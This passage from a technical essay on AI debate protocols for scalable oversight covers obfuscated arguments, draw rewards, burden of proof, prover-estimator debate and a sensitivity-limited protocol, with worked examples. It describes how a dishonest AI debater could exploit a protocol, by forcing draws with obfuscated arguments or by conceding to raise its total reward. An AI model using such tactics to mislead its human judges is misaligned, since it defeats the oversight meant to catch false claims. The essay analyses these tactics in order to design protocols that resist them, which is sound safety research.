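The same problem arises without cycles. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic effort. Buhl and colleagues point out that in older debate protocols a dishonest debater could use one to force a draw.

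Giving both sides zero reward for a draw removes the incentive to force one, but the two rewards no longer add up to a constant. One model plays both sides in Kenton and colleagues' setup, so it could raise its total reward by having one side concede whenever a draw was likely. It can't do this when the rewards are r and 1 − r. Leaving drawn debates out of training doesn't help much either, because a debater about to lose still avoids the loss.

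We could instead count every draw as a loss for one side, as a burden of proof does. The two sides' scores still add up to a constant, but the other side can win by forcing a draw. A critic can do this with just a contradiction if draws count against the solver, and a solver can do it by leaving each objection unresolved if they count against the critic. Counting draws against the solver is reasonable if wrongly rejecting an answer does much less harm than wrongly accepting one.

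The reward and the reported result don't have to match. A judge can tell users that a debate is unresolved and still reward the side without the burden of proof.

### Protocols that reject fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden of proof on the debater who makes the claim, called the prover. The prover breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other debater, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

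An obfuscated argument therefore no longer earns a draw. The estimator can assign low probabilities to the smaller claims, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any of them is unreasonable. The price is that the protocol also rejects some true claims. It accepts only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in these probabilities. With an unstable argument, the prover loses on average, even if the conclusion is true. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.)

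Buhl and colleagues describe the same outcome as returning no answer. This description is accurate for users, because rejecting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. In training, though, the outcome is a loss for the prover. Buhl and colleagues consider returning no answer safe, but note that the protocol isn't very useful if many important questions have only unstable arguments.

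In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. The first debater breaks the claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true.
2. The second debater checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If it is too sensitive, the first debater loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.
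4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the claim that remains.

To measure sensitivity, we give each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the claims' weights. The second debater picks each claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the first debater's errors have a total weight of at least 1, so the chance of picking one is at least 1/ρ when the sensitivity is at most ρ. Over d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ.

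Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on the subject support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the debater counts as support don't support it. The sensitivity is 4, and checking one of those papers at random exposes the error at least a quarter of the time. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity is 50, so the debater loses if the limit is below 50.

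With a limit of 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that can only ask for human judgments, without examining how people reach them, can do substantially better. The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove is weaker because it holds only on average over many questions and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. Neither paper tests its protocol on AI debaters.

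Neither protocol deals with attack cycles directly, because repeatedly breaking a claim into smaller ones produces a tree, which has no cycles. But we can apply the sensitivity measure to the debate between A and B by treating each of the nine possible attacks among A, B and s, including self-attacks, as a smaller claim. Under preferred semantics, B's win depends on five of them: B and s must both attack A, A must not attack s, and neither B nor s may attack B. Getting any one of these wrong would cancel the win, so the sensitivity is 5.

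If we replace s with an ordinary objection that nobody answers, the sensitivity is still 5, although one of the five ways to cancel the win now takes two mistakes at once. A limit on sensitivity would therefore reject both of B's wins or neither, even though only one of them depends on a worthless objection.
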